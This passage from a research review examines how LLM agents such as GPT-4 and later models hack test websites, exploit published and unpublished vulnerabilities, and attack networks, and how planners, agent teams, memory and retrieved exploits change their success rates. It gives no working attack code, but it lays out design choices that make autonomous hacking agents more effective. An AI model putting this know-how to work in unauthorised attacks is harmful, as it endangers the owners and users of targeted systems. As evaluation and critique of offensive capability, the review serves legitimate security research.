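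GPT-4 hacked 11 of the 15 sites (73.3%) when given five attempts of up to ten minutes at each. It succeeded in 42.7% of single attempts. It hacked all four sites the researchers rated easy, five of the six medium ones and two of the five hard ones. GPT-3.5 hacked one site, and eight open models hacked none.

One of the longer attacks, against a database, took 44 actions on average, or 38 without the dead ends, and GPT-4 completed it in four of five attempts. If every step had to succeed the first time, an 80% success rate over 38 steps would require 99.4% reliability per step. GPT-4 was probably less reliable than that and recovered from some of its errors, although five attempts are too few to measure its success rate well.

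The researchers then removed the documents, the detailed prompt, or both. Removing the documents reduced performance more than removing the prompt, but in either case GPT-4 hacked none of the hard sites and few of the medium ones. Without both, it did about as badly as GPT-3.5. Fang and colleagues report that its success rate fell from 73% to 13%, which would leave two sites.

The benefit from documents is surprising, because articles from HackTricks had not helped GPT-4-Turbo on the Linux machines. But this agent had only a small set of documents, and they may also have reminded GPT-4 which kinds of attack to try. The documents covered the types of weakness in both hard sites that the agent hacked. It also failed on those two sites when it had the documents but not the detailed prompt, so the documents alone were not enough.

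Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, objected that the study had no comparison with existing security tools. One of them, sqlmap, had long automated even the hardest database attack that GPT-4 carried out. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 gave attackers something new, but it matters less to whether GPT-4 could run an attack with little scaffolding.

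Rohlf's complaint about secrecy matters more here. Fang and colleagues did not publish the prompt or details of the test sites, and shared the prompt only with researchers who asked. Success on the hard sites depended on that prompt, so readers could not inspect one of the most important parts of the experiment. It is also unclear how much information the sites exposed. In one attack, GPT-4 read the source code that built a site's database query, which visitors to a real site normally cannot see.

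The researchers also ran the agent on about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained. It found one vulnerability, a cross-site scripting flaw on a site that held no personal information. Nobody knows how many of the sites were vulnerable, so the agent's success rate can't be calculated. But this was the only test in the three studies on sites that nobody had prepared, and it gives little reason to expect a 73% success rate outside the laboratory.

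### Published vulnerabilities and a 91-line agent

In April 2024, the same month as Chauvin's write-up, the group reported a result that seems to contradict him. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities in real open-source software. A one-day vulnerability is already public, but the system's owner has not yet fixed it. Fourteen of the 15 came from the CVE catalogue. Most were in web software, but others were in a program for managing containers and a Python package.

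The agent was a 91-line ReAct loop. GPT-4 could use a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter, and could retrieve the vulnerability's CVE description. The agent had no planner and could not hand work to other agents.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (86.7%) at least once in five attempts. The nine other models and two open-source vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none, although the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the targets. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's success rate is wide, from about 60% to 98%. The sample also excludes vulnerabilities the researchers could not reproduce, which may have made it easier than a typical selection.

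GPT-4 succeeded in only 40% of single attempts. If every vulnerability had the same 40% chance and the attempts were independent, all five attempts at a vulnerability would fail with probability 0.6^5, or 8%. GPT-4 would then exploit an average of 92% of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 13.8, which is 0.8 more than the 13 it did exploit.

GPT-4's 40% success rate reflects mixed results on most of the vulnerabilities. It succeeded 30 times across 13 vulnerabilities, at least once on each, so all five attempts can have worked on at most four. It never exploited the other two. All five attempts therefore had the same outcome on at most 6 of the 15 vulnerabilities (40%), compared with 83% on METR's tasks. The comparison is loose because METR's set mixes tasks that are very easy and very hard for a given model, which makes identical outcomes more common.

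GPT-4 often failed at an attack it was able to carry out, but trying again was usually enough. Repeated attempts more than doubled its score with no change to the agent. More elaborate scaffolding would therefore have to do better than five runs of a 91-line program, at least where the attacker can try five times.

Repeated attempts helped less on the websites. With a 42.7% success rate per attempt, five independent attempts would have let GPT-4 hack 94% of the sites, but it hacked only 73% because it failed every attempt on four of them. GPT-4 had to find each site's weakness itself, and it tended to repeat the same choice. On one site, it tried the right attack only when it started with that attack.

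Scaffolding and input seem to partly explain why GPT-4 never exploited two of the vulnerabilities. One was in a web application whose menus depended on scripts, and the agent tried to use buttons before it had made them available. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, while the prompt was in English. Web pages also used up most of the budget. An average run read 347,000 tokens and wrote 1,700, and in one successful attack 70 of the 100 steps went into navigating the site.

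### Without the description

When Fang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%) in five attempts, down from 13. GPT-4 depended heavily on the description, which is a hint like those on the Linux machines.

Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. If the description had helped only with the search, GPT-4 should have exploited most of the vulnerabilities it found by itself. Either the description also helped with exploitation, or the agent had too little room left in its context window by the time it found the flaw.

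*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) offers an explanation for the gap between 87% and 7%. The agent had web search, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, each linked from the official catalogue entry and most only a few lines long. An agent with a vulnerability's description could look up the exploit and adapt it, but without the description it would not know what to look up. The gap may therefore partly reflect access to finished exploits.

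Fang and colleagues took some care over contamination. Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, and it exploited nine of those. But a training cutoff doesn't stop an agent from finding exploits through web search. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 the description of one vulnerability but no web search, and it failed because the description omitted a detail that the public exploits include. However, he tested only one vulnerability this way, and an agent with a terminal might have worked out the missing detail by experiment.

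Logs of what the agent searched for would settle the matter, but Fang and colleagues released no logs, code or prompts. They say OpenAI asked them not to publish the prompts. They also suggest that their prompt is the main reason their agent did much better than one Phuong and colleagues tested at about the same time. If so, outsiders have to ask the group for the most important part of the scaffolding before they can check it. Until someone repeats the test without web search, the 87% is best read as GPT-4's success rate when a description, and often a working example, is available.

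Fang and colleagues expected planning and sub-agents to help with the harder task. Without a description, the agent listed several possible types of attack, chose one and kept trying variations of it without going back to try another type. It took 21 actions on average, compared with 24 when it had a description, although it had more to do. The researchers suspected that the context window was filling up. A planner could keep the list of untried attacks, and a sub-agent could start each one with an empty context window.

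### A planner, a manager and six specialists

The third study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested this idea with a multi-agent system called HPTSA. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and weaknesses to attack. A team manager chooses a specialist for each job, reads the results and can send the same specialist back with better instructions. Four of the six specialists handle one type of attack each, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one covers web hacking in general. Each specialist has its own prompt and five or six documents.

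A zero-day vulnerability is one that a system's owner does not know about. The vulnerabilities in this study were already public, but they appeared after GPT-4's training cutoff, and the agents received no descriptions of them. The researchers say they made sure the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities online. Kang's group does not seem to have replied to Rohlf directly, but this precaution means his main objection does not apply to the third study.

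In one attempt on a small content-management system, for example, the manager ran the cross-site scripting specialist three times. In the first run, the specialist logged in with its assigned account, listed some ideas and stopped. In the second, it reached the administration page and exploited a different flaw from the one in the catalogue. In the third, it found the catalogued one. The specialist in database attacks failed in all three of its runs. The manager then told another specialist to concentrate on the administration page, and that specialist exploited a second catalogued vulnerability in its first run.

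In the first version of the study, the agent team exploited 53% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts and succeeded in 33.3% of single attempts. In a later revision, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues replaced two vulnerabilities, gave the database specialist sqlmap and reported lower scores, 42% and 18%. The set lists only 14 vulnerabilities, so 42% is about six of them. The table uses the revised figures. Except for the agent team's scores and the zeros, its values are approximate because they are calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

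| Agent, all with GPT-4 except the scanners | Exploited within five attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no description | 21% | 4% |
| Full team, no description | 42% | 18% |
| Team without documents | 34% | 9% |
| Team with one general agent instead of specialists | 21% | 9% |
| Specialists chosen at random, no planner or manager | 7% | 1% |
| One agent with the description | 76% | not calculated |
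| ZAP and Metasploit | 0% | 0% |

Per attempt, the team was 4.3 times as successful as the single agent, but it was only twice as successful over five attempts. A team attempt is larger, since it can include nine or more runs by specialist agents. One attempt by the team exploited about as many vulnerabilities as five attempts by the single agent.

Despite its many runs, the team spent only about 25% more per attempt than the single agent in the study of one-day vulnerabilities ($4.39 on average, compared with $3.52). The team's software removed images, styling and other irrelevant code from each web page before GPT-4 read it, which may have kept the cost of those runs down. If the single agent still read the full pages, some of the team's advantage came from this filter rather than from teamwork.

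The small sample limits what the comparison can show. With five attempts at each of the 14 vulnerabilities, the team exploited about three more vulnerabilities than the single agent. If the team exploited every vulnerability the single agent did, plus three others, the two differed on only three vulnerabilities, and by chance alone all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time. The success rate per attempt, about 13 in 70 for the team and 3 in 70 for the single agent, is better evidence, although the attempts repeat the same 14 vulnerabilities.

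### Documents, tools or division of labour

Without the documents, the team succeeded half as often per attempt, but over five attempts it exploited only about one fewer vulnerability than the six it exploited with them. So the documents mostly made GPT-4 succeed more often at attacks it could sometimes carry out without them. In the first version, removing them cut the success rate per attempt to a quarter, which again suggests that these ratios are unstable.

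When one general agent replaced the specialists, the team exploited half as many vulnerabilities. This reduced team, a planner and a manager directing an ordinary agent, exploited no more vulnerabilities in five attempts than the single agent working alone. It succeeded about twice as often per attempt, but that could be because each attempt included several runs. Judging by these figures, dividing the work helped GPT-4 little unless the agents had been prepared for particular attacks.

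Preparation without coordination was even less useful, since specialists chosen at random did worse than the single agent. But this is a harsh test, because most weaknesses suit only one or two of the six specialists. It shows that the choice of specialist matters, but a simple program could have avoided that choice by sending every specialist to every site in turn. The researchers did not test that, nor did they give a single agent all of the specialists' documents and tools. Without those two comparisons, nobody can say how much of the gain required a language model as planner and manager.

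The researchers also adapted the prompts for each vulnerability, for example to supply a user account. They withheld the prompts and code in this study too, so readers can't check whether any prompt revealed more than that.

The peer-reviewed version, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), adds a test of MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent system, which exploited none of the vulnerabilities. Replacing GPT-4 with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did not improve the team's results. Two large open models scored zero even inside the team. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, refused 31% of the time, and both often repeated the same wrong approach. As with the fact list for privilege escalation, scaffolding that helped GPT-4 was not enough to make other models succeed.

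Dividing the work among agents could not fix some failures. One vulnerability was in a part of a ticketing system that no page on the site mentioned, and the planner could only assign pages it had found. Another was on a page with no visible input field. Zhu and colleagues suggest searching for hidden pages by brute force, which ordinary software can do.

### CVE-Bench

The three studies together cover fewer than 50 weaknesses, and the same group later built a larger test. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces 40 web application vulnerabilities, all rated critical and published within six weeks in May and June 2024. An attack succeeds if it achieves any of eight results, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. A program on the target checks for these results. The researchers also published the code.

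GPT-4o ran in three kinds of scaffolding, with five attempts of up to 30 rounds each. The first was the standard agent from Cybench, and the second was the team design from the zero-day study, with sqlmap. The third was AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that summarises each result, criticises its own reasoning and plans the next step.

The results section reports best scores of 13% without a description and 25% with one. The introduction instead gives 13% with a description, and *CyberEvolver* (2026), which lists published scores on the benchmark, gives 10% and 12.5%. By any of these figures, GPT-4o exploited at most a quarter of the vulnerabilities with a description, far below GPT-4's 87% a year earlier.

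The contrast is consistent with a short official description usually not being enough to exploit a vulnerability. It does not prove that the earlier agent had copied public exploits, because the agents, models and vulnerabilities all differ. Zhu and colleagues say that the descriptions are brief and that agents still had to explore several options to understand the flaw. The Cybench agent had the most trouble with this, and its success rate with a description was only 2.5%. It tended to scan every port on the target even though the task named the right one.

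CVE-Bench also gives a better idea of what the team contributed. Without vulnerability descriptions, 68% of the team's successes involved reading the database, compared with none of AutoGPT's. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to sqlmap, which finds and exploits database weaknesses automatically. In one run, sqlmap had already confirmed a weakness when the supervising agent told the database specialist to write the attack without it. Twelve attempts failed before the supervisor returned to sqlmap, which then extracted the data, so the team's structure delayed the attack in this case.

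But sqlmap alone was not enough either, since the Cybench agent also tried it on most of the vulnerabilities. Zhu and colleagues report that AutoGPT, a single agent that reflected on its results, had the highest score over five attempts on this larger set of vulnerabilities. It cost $0.80 to $1.00 per task, compared with $1.70 for the team. So one agent did at least as well as the team for roughly half the money, which fits Peng and colleagues' results with general-purpose agents on a newer model.

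### Newer models on real vulnerabilities

By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting 90% on CVE-Bench for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *CyberEvolver*. That score comes from the benchmark's first version. A later audit found problems with how that version judged success, which the developers corrected in version 2. These problems may have inflated the 90%, but GPT-4o's low scores come from the first version too, and the gap between the two models is much wider than any difference scaffolding made with GPT-4o.

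Newer models can also write exploits they could not have looked up. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, gave two agents a vulnerability that had no public exploit, in a small JavaScript engine called QuickJS. Both developed working exploits by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. Heelan published the code and the agents' raw output, so others can check the result in a way that Rohlf could not check GPT-4's. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent security fixes in the Firefox browser.

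These results do not show that GPT-4 could have done the same in 2024, and exploitation remains difficult in software with stronger protections. *ExploitGym* contains 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Google's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the vulnerabilities (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120 (13%).

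## PentestGPT and explicit planning

The planner in the Illinois team was one part of a larger system, and the experiments could not show how much it contributed. PentestGPT, an older system, is built around a planner. Its developers included the planner because GPT-4 could carry out many individual steps of a penetration test but lost track of the test as a whole.

### How GPT-4 lost track

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested GPT-4 without a planner on 13 practice machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub. They divided the known solutions into 182 subtasks, such as scanning for services or reading source code for flaws. GPT-4 ran in an ordinary chat window. Certified penetration testers typed its commands into a terminal and reported the results, under instructions not to correct even obvious mistakes. They did, however, adjust commands that GPT-4 had written for an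 older version of a tool, and they used their own knowledge to operate graphical programs.

GPT-4 completed the attack on four of the seven easy machines, one of the four medium ones and neither of the two hard ones. It completed 95 of the 182 subtasks (52%). Chauvin's agent solved two of seven easy machines. The difference may be because a person at the keyboard avoids the terminal problems that caused most of that agent's failures, although both samples are tiny.

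Lost context, where the model stopped taking account of earlier results, was the most common cause of GPT-4's failures, but it made up only 18 of the 75 causes the researchers list. Another 10 were deadlocks, and most of the rest were wrong commands, misread output or exploits that GPT-4 could not write. A planner mainly addresses lost context and deadlocks, which together make up 37% of the causes.

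GPT-4 also pursued whatever had come up last until it had nothing left to try, while an experienced tester would compare all the open possibilities. It most often departed from the standard solution by proposing to guess passwords, which it did 92 times.

### Three modules and a task tree

PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each a separate conversation with the model. The reasoning module keeps the overall plan and chooses the next subtask. The generation module turns that subtask into detailed steps and then into commands. The parsing module condenses tool output, source code and web pages for the reasoning module.

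The plan is a task tree of the kind described earlier, written as a text outline. A simplified one might look like this:

- Test the target machine
  - Scan for services (completed: file server, remote login, website)
  - File server: try to log in without a password (succeeded)
  - Remote login: guess the password (failed)
  - Website (in progress)
    - Look for hidden pages (to do)
    - Test the input fields (to do)

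Suppose the tester now looks for hidden pages and finds one for administrators. The parsing module reduces the output to that finding, and the reasoning module marks the subtask as completed. PentestGPT then checks that only the lowest entries in the tree have changed. If the model has altered anything higher up, PentestGPT makes it correct the tree, which guards against accidental changes to the plan. The reasoning module next lists the open subtasks, estimates which is most likely to lead to a successful attack, and passes that one on. The failed password guess stays in the tree, so it is part of the model's input at every choice, however long ago it happened.

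### The person at the keyboard

According to the paper's introduction, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 alone and 228.6% more than GPT-3.5 alone. Both percentages are consistent with PentestGPT completing 138 subtasks, but the 58.6% figure requires GPT-4 alone to have completed 87. GPT-4 completed 95 in the first test, which would make the gain 45%. PentestGPT also solved 4 of 10 machines then active on Hack The Box, for $131.50 in model fees, and placed 24th among 248 teams in a capture-the-flag competition.

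None of this was end to end, because a person carried out every action. That alone does not bias the comparison with GPT-4, since a person typed GPT-4's commands too. But PentestGPT also let the tester edit the task tree if the model had marked a subtask wrongly or completed it poorly. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a demonstration in which PentestGPT's author worked out, without the agent's help, that a firewall was making a tool fail. It is unclear how much such human help contributed to the measured results.

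A later test gives less reason to credit the design. In their 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on the same 13 machines and counted the best of three trials. It gained control of five, as many as GPT-4 had in a plain chat window in 2023. Scoring and command handling may have differed between the two tests, but a large benefit from the task tree should have been visible.

*AutoPentest* compared its agent with a person relaying commands from ChatGPT. Each completed between 15% and 25% of the subtasks, which suggests that replacing the person with software does not have to lower the score. The agent cost $96.20 across all the experiments, while a month of ChatGPT cost $20.

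### What human planning adds to GPT-4o

If a model's main difficulty is dividing an attack into subtasks, it should do much better when a person divides the attack for it. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o on 33 tasks. Twenty-two are basic exercises like those in security courses, and 11 use real published vulnerabilities. The agent starts on a separate machine and has to find the target, break in and read a flag.

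The unaided agent already had a fair amount of scaffolding. At each step, one model call summarised the run so far, a second wrote a thought and a third chose the action. The researchers separated thought from action because the model's actions often didn't follow from its thoughts when it wrote both in the same call. In the assisted version, a person supplied one subtask at a time. GPT-4o worked on it alone, wrote a report and waited for the next one.

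| Tasks solved by GPT-4o | Alone | With a person's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (5) | 1 | 4 |
| Web security (7) | 2 | 4 |
| Network security (6) | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography (4) | 0 | 1 |
| All basic tasks (22) | 6 | 13 |
| Real vulnerabilities (11) | 1 | 8 |

Working alone, GPT-4o solved 6 of the 22 basic tasks (27%). When a person gave it subtasks, it solved 59%. On the real vulnerabilities, its success rate rose from 9% alone to 73% with subtasks.

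The gain was larger on real vulnerabilities partly because each had a ready-made exploit in Metasploit, so much of the work was finding the right one. GPT-4o alone got through reconnaissance on only about six of the 11 targets, because it tended to accept the scanner's description of a service without examining the service itself. Once it identified the software, it usually picked the right exploit but often set it up wrongly. The assisted agent found all 11 vulnerabilities and exploited nine, but ran out of steps on one of those nine.

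The gain should not be credited to planning alone. The person read each report and could adapt the next subtask, and one sample instruction tells the agent to correct a mistake it has made. The program also cleared the agent's working memory after each subtask, which kept the prompts short. On the one task whose full instructions appear in the paper, unaided GPT-4o also received the main stages in order, so a bare list of stages was probably not what it lacked. Encouragement to keep looking, shorter prompts and correction of errors may have mattered more.

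The scores also appear to come from a single run per task. When Gioacchini and colleagues ran one of the 16 failed tasks ten more times, GPT-4o exploited the weakness unaided in 40% of the runs. Several attempts per task would have raised the unaided score, though probably not enough to close such a wide gap.

Even with a person planning, GPT-4o failed nine basic tasks. On one website it kept attacking the wrong type of database query, and on another it kept using a type of attack that did not fit the flaw. In these cases the subtask was clear, but the model lacked the knowledge to complete it or did not change its approach. These results suggest roughly how much a very good planner could help GPT-4o, and using GPT-4o itself as the planner would presumably help less.

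### Stages in a fixed order

Developers can fix the order of the work in advance instead of relying on the model's judgement to plan it. *AutoPT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined stages and moves between them by rule. AutoPT runs a vulnerability scanner on a website, selects one of the reported vulnerabilities, looks up information about it, tries to exploit it and checks the result. Ordinary software does the final check and the selection, which favours vulnerabilities that are serious and easy to exploit. If the check fails, AutoPT tries again, and after a set number of failures it selects another vulnerability from the list. Each stage receives only the previous stage's output, which keeps the context short.

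The test set has 20 known vulnerabilities in web software, with five runs on each. Half of the vulnerabilities are simple, meaning the exploit takes fewer than three steps. The paper's main claim is that AutoPT raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini from 22% with a ReAct loop to 41%. However, the results section gives 36% for AutoPT, and its scores for the individual vulnerabilities average 37%. The paper also lists 90 failed runs for the ReAct loop, which would be a 10% success rate if there were 100 runs. AutoPT probably did better than the loop, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

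GPT-4o succeeded in 26% of its AutoPT runs, a lower rate than the smaller GPT-4o mini, but it exploited ten of the vulnerabilities at least once, compared with eight for GPT-4o mini. The smaller model was more consistent on fewer vulnerabilities, so the ranking depends on whether an attacker gets one attempt or five.

Wu and colleagues also built a version of PentestGPT's task tree that ran without a person, which makes it a more direct test of the idea for end-to-end work. It seems to have done worse than the plain loop. The paper lists 96 failed runs for GPT-4o with the tree and 86 without it, and 97 and 90 for GPT-4o mini. The tree kept GPT-4o working for longer but didn't make it more accurate. The model gave up early in 40 of the failed runs instead of 65, but wrong commands contributed to 63 instead of 16.

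Unlike the loop, AutoPT could check whether an attack had succeeded. For each target, the researchers stored text that appears only after a successful attack, and AutoPT keeps going until it finds that text or runs out of attempts. GPT-4o mini gave up early in 57 of its 90 failed runs with the loop, so adding the same check and an automatic restart to the loop might have removed much of the difference. The researchers also screened the reference pages that the agent looked up to make sure they contained the key information about each exploit. Some of the success may therefore come from finding a working example, as in the Illinois study of published vulnerabilities.

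Extra spending does not explain the result. The AutoPT runs with GPT-4o mini cost $0.99 in total and took about half as long as the ReAct loop, which cost $3.49.

### Estimating which path deserves the effort

Neither the task tree nor the state machine estimates how hard a path will be. Deng and colleagues consider this the main gap in existing agents, and in February 2026 they presented PentestGPT v2 to fill it.

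The researchers base their argument on the 200 failed runs described earlier. They call a failure Type A if the agent described the right attack but lacked the tool or knowledge to carry it out, and Type B if the agent had already used its tools successfully but went about the attack badly. Type B failures include forgetting earlier findings (18% of all failures), committing too early to one path or continuing to explore without attacking (28%), and completing separate stages without connecting them (12%). The researchers think all of these happen because agents can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30.

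PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a difficulty index for each open path:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the model's estimate of the number of steps needed, scaled so that the shortest open path scores 0 and the longest scores 1. *E* is the average strength of the evidence along the path, where a service the agent has only identified scores 0.3 and a working password scores 1. *C* is the share of the context window in use. *S* is the path's success rate so far, smoothed with the usual formula so that it is 0.5 before any attempt.

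Scaling *H* compensates for the model's inaccurate step estimates. In a pilot, GPT-4o's estimates of the number of steps were off by 4.2 on average, but it ranked the paths fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. *C* is included because models follow instructions less reliably as the context window fills. In a test of GPT-4o and two other models from 2024, accuracy fell from 94% to 61% when the context took up 80% of the window.

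Suppose a fifth of the context window is in use. A short path with a confirmed flaw and a public exploit (*H* = 0, *E* = 0.8) has a difficulty of 0.20. A long path where the agent has only identified a service (*H* = 1, *E* = 0.3) has a difficulty of 0.65. The agent attacks if the difficulty is below 0.3 and gathers more information if it is above 0.6. Between those values, the model decides which to do. If the difficulty stays above 0.8 after at least three attempts, the program abandons the path.

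The published numbers make that last rule hard to trigger. On the longest open path with the weakest listed evidence, three failures in three attempts lower *S* to 0.2, and the index is 0.67 plus a fifth of *C*. It therefore passes 0.8 only when the context window is about two-thirds full, but the program starts to compress the context at 40%. The paper reports an average of 4.2 abandoned paths per machine, so either the window often filled up anyway or the program works somewhat differently from its description.

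To choose the next path, the program adds the model's estimate of the chance of success to a bonus for paths it has tried less often, then subtracts half the difficulty. Each result raises or lowers the estimate for that path. Ordinary software stores the tree of paths outside the model's conversation, so the model cannot corrupt it. When the agent takes over a machine, that machine becomes the start of a new branch. A newly found password can reopen paths the program had abandoned.

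### Results with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-4o

The table adds the 13 machines, the memory component and the original PentestGPT to the GPT-5.2 results given earlier. Those results are all in thinking mode. Each row below the plain shell loop adds one component.

| Scaffolding | XBOW challenges | Machines taken over, of 13 | GOAD machines, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| Plain shell loop | 54% | 8 | 2 |
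| Loop with purpose-built tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Tools and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Tools, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

With this model, the original PentestGPT did no better than the plain loop. The new version did much better than both, so planning may still help a strong model if the planner is good enough. Adding the planner gained two more of the 13 machines, but results on that set varied by about one machine between trials, so this evidence is only suggestive. The researchers never tested the planner without the purpose-built tools.

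Memory added almost as much as the planner, including eight points on XBOW. The memory component also selects which facts and past actions go into each prompt. On such short challenges, this selection may explain the benefit better than recall does.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode, the full system solved 91% of the XBOW challenges, compared with 60% for the best of four older systems. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 79% and 54%. Deng and colleagues conclude that better models cannot replace this kind of planning. Their results give this some support, since the gap stayed about the same when thinking mode was switched on. With GPT-5.2, it was 24 points in both modes. But the gap reflects the new tools as well as the planner, and results from three models of one generation are not enough to tell what later models will need.

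The main comparisons test GPT-4o only with the older systems, but the researchers used it to tune PentestGPT v2 on 30 other Hack The Box machines. There, the system completed 73.8% of the subtasks. This fell to 68.4% when it chose paths without subtracting their estimated difficulty, so the difficulty estimate seems to have helped GPT-4o a little. The result overstates how well the planner works, because the researchers picked the settings that scored best on these same machines. They also report no results for a plain loop on these machines, so the total value of the scaffolding for GPT-4o remains unknown.

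On the 13 machines, the new planner made the agent switch paths sooner. The original PentestGPT followed a path for 12.4 steps on average, while v2 switched after 5.1 and explored more than twice as many paths. On Falafel, one of the hard machines, the original obtained protected passwords and then made 47 failed attempts to crack them. The new version also failed at first, but it moved on and found a flaw in how the website compares passwords. Retrieval supplied a document about that flaw, so planning alone does not explain the success. All 13 machines also have public solutions, which the models may have seen.

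PlayerTwo, the only machine that v2 never took over, uses a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the right service, failed three times and abandoned the path. It could not tell from its index whether a path was hopeless or needed a new idea.

PentestGPT v2 also competed live with Claude Opus 4.1 on 13 new Hack The Box machines, which reduces the concern about public solutions because none had been published yet. It took over all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the top difficulty category. No simpler agent took part with the same model, so it is unclear how much the planner contributed to this result.

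### A memory of explored areas

If agents fail on long tasks because they forget what they have examined, keeping a record should help. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, added such a record to two PentestGPT programs. One follows the 2023 design, in which a person types the commands, and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model. The other is a newer program from the PentestGPT project that runs by itself, here with Claude Opus 4.8. In the newer program, one model call chooses a task, another carries it out, and ordinary software stores every result in a database. The call that chooses tasks receives only a selection of recent results, so the added record was meant to restore the results it no longer receives.

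The notes did not improve the outcome in either program. The newer program took over all three practice machines in every counted run, with or without the notes. On one machine, Tr0ll, it averaged 6.3 planning decisions with the notes and 9 without them, over three runs each. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, because the agent never repeated a search in either condition, so the notes had no repetition to prevent.

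They tested notes in the older program only on Metasploitable 2, which it solved every time anyway in an average of 2.4 rounds. The notes made each round take 2.9 times as long. Neither test reveals much about memory in general, since forgetting could hardly have affected such short attacks. The results also don't contradict the gain from memory in the longer attacks on GOAD.

The case for a planning bottleneck comes from three failed runs by the older program, which Lovelace and colleagues reviewed. In all three, the agent kept varying a tactic that had not worked. In one, it could already run commands on the machine, but it spent about six rounds on the same route to full control and missed the stored passwords that would have led to it. In another, it found a file whose name was the password but tried the file's contents instead. In one run the agent also forgot that it had completed an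 analysis and repeated it, but that run ended because the agent misread an address it had found.

Some of these are failures to recognise a clue, and recognising clues is a different skill from deciding where to spend effort. Three exploratory runs of the newer program with Claude Opus 5 on Enigma, a longer Hack The Box machine, provide better evidence. Each run used up its 60 planning decisions without breaking in. The planner created 56 to 59 tasks per run, nearly all of which examined or tested the same two services in ever finer detail. The final records show no exploitation attempts in two of the runs and four failed attempts in the third. The planner never issued the same task twice, and the database kept every finding, so lost information is an unlikely cause.

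Opus 5 is far stronger than any GPT-4-class model, so this kind of failure has persisted through several generations. But the program may be partly responsible, because it makes the model divide the attack into small tasks and choose one at a time. Nobody ran Opus 5 on Enigma in a plain loop to find out. Lovelace and colleagues suggest a planner that sticks with one concrete attack idea, limits the effort spent on it, and then forces a change. They did not test PentestGPT v2 on Enigma, although its difficulty index already does something similar.

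## Attacks across whole networks

Most of the tests so far end when the agent controls one machine or exploits one flaw. In the strictest sense, an end-to-end attack would also require the agent to use that machine to reach others and, through them, its target.

The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, followed this pattern. The attackers broke into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. They found plain-text passwords on one of the servers and used them to log in to database servers and copy personal data from 48 databases.

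### Forty networks and a plain terminal

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, including a copy of Equifax's network, and generated the other 30 with a program. The goal is to copy data in some networks and to gain full control of important machines in others.

Each network has between 2 and 48 targets. A system succeeds on a network if it takes at least one target in at least one of five attempts. This measure is generous, since a system that copies one of Equifax's 48 databases in one of five attempts counts as succeeding.

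The researchers first tested existing systems on ten of the networks. The system closest to a terminal loop gives the model a shell and a prompt that the researchers wrote with an expert at a leading AI company. With it, GPT-4o took no target on any network in 50 attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took some data from one network, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took some from two.

Adding more of the usual scaffolding did not help. Two other agents, which use techniques such as reflection and ReAct, took nothing. PentestGPT with GPT-4o also took nothing, although a person entered its commands, and it gave up after six commands at most. Caldera, a conventional attack program with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, took nothing either.

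Singer and colleagues then compared the terminal agent's logs with their own solutions. The agent completed 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model and the network. On the two networks where it did best, 47% to 90% of what it tried was irrelevant to the solution, such as attacking services that had no flaw. This measure is somewhat harsh because it can count reasonable exploration as irrelevant. But the agent also got 6% to 41% of its tasks wrong by using incorrect commands.

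After breaking into one machine, the terminal agent often sent every later command through the original exploit instead of installing a program that would give it a stable connection. That approach becomes less reliable with each machine added to the chain. Command output also accumulated in the model's context. In one attempt, Sonnet 4 ran 108 commands and ended with 54,000 tokens in its context, more than six times what Chauvin's GPT-4 could hold.

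### What Incalmo does for the model

Incalmo is a layer of purpose-built attack tools between the model and the terminal. The model writes short Python functions that request one or more of five tasks, and ordinary software carries them out.

| Task the model requests | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Runs standard scanners and records the machines, services and flaws they find |
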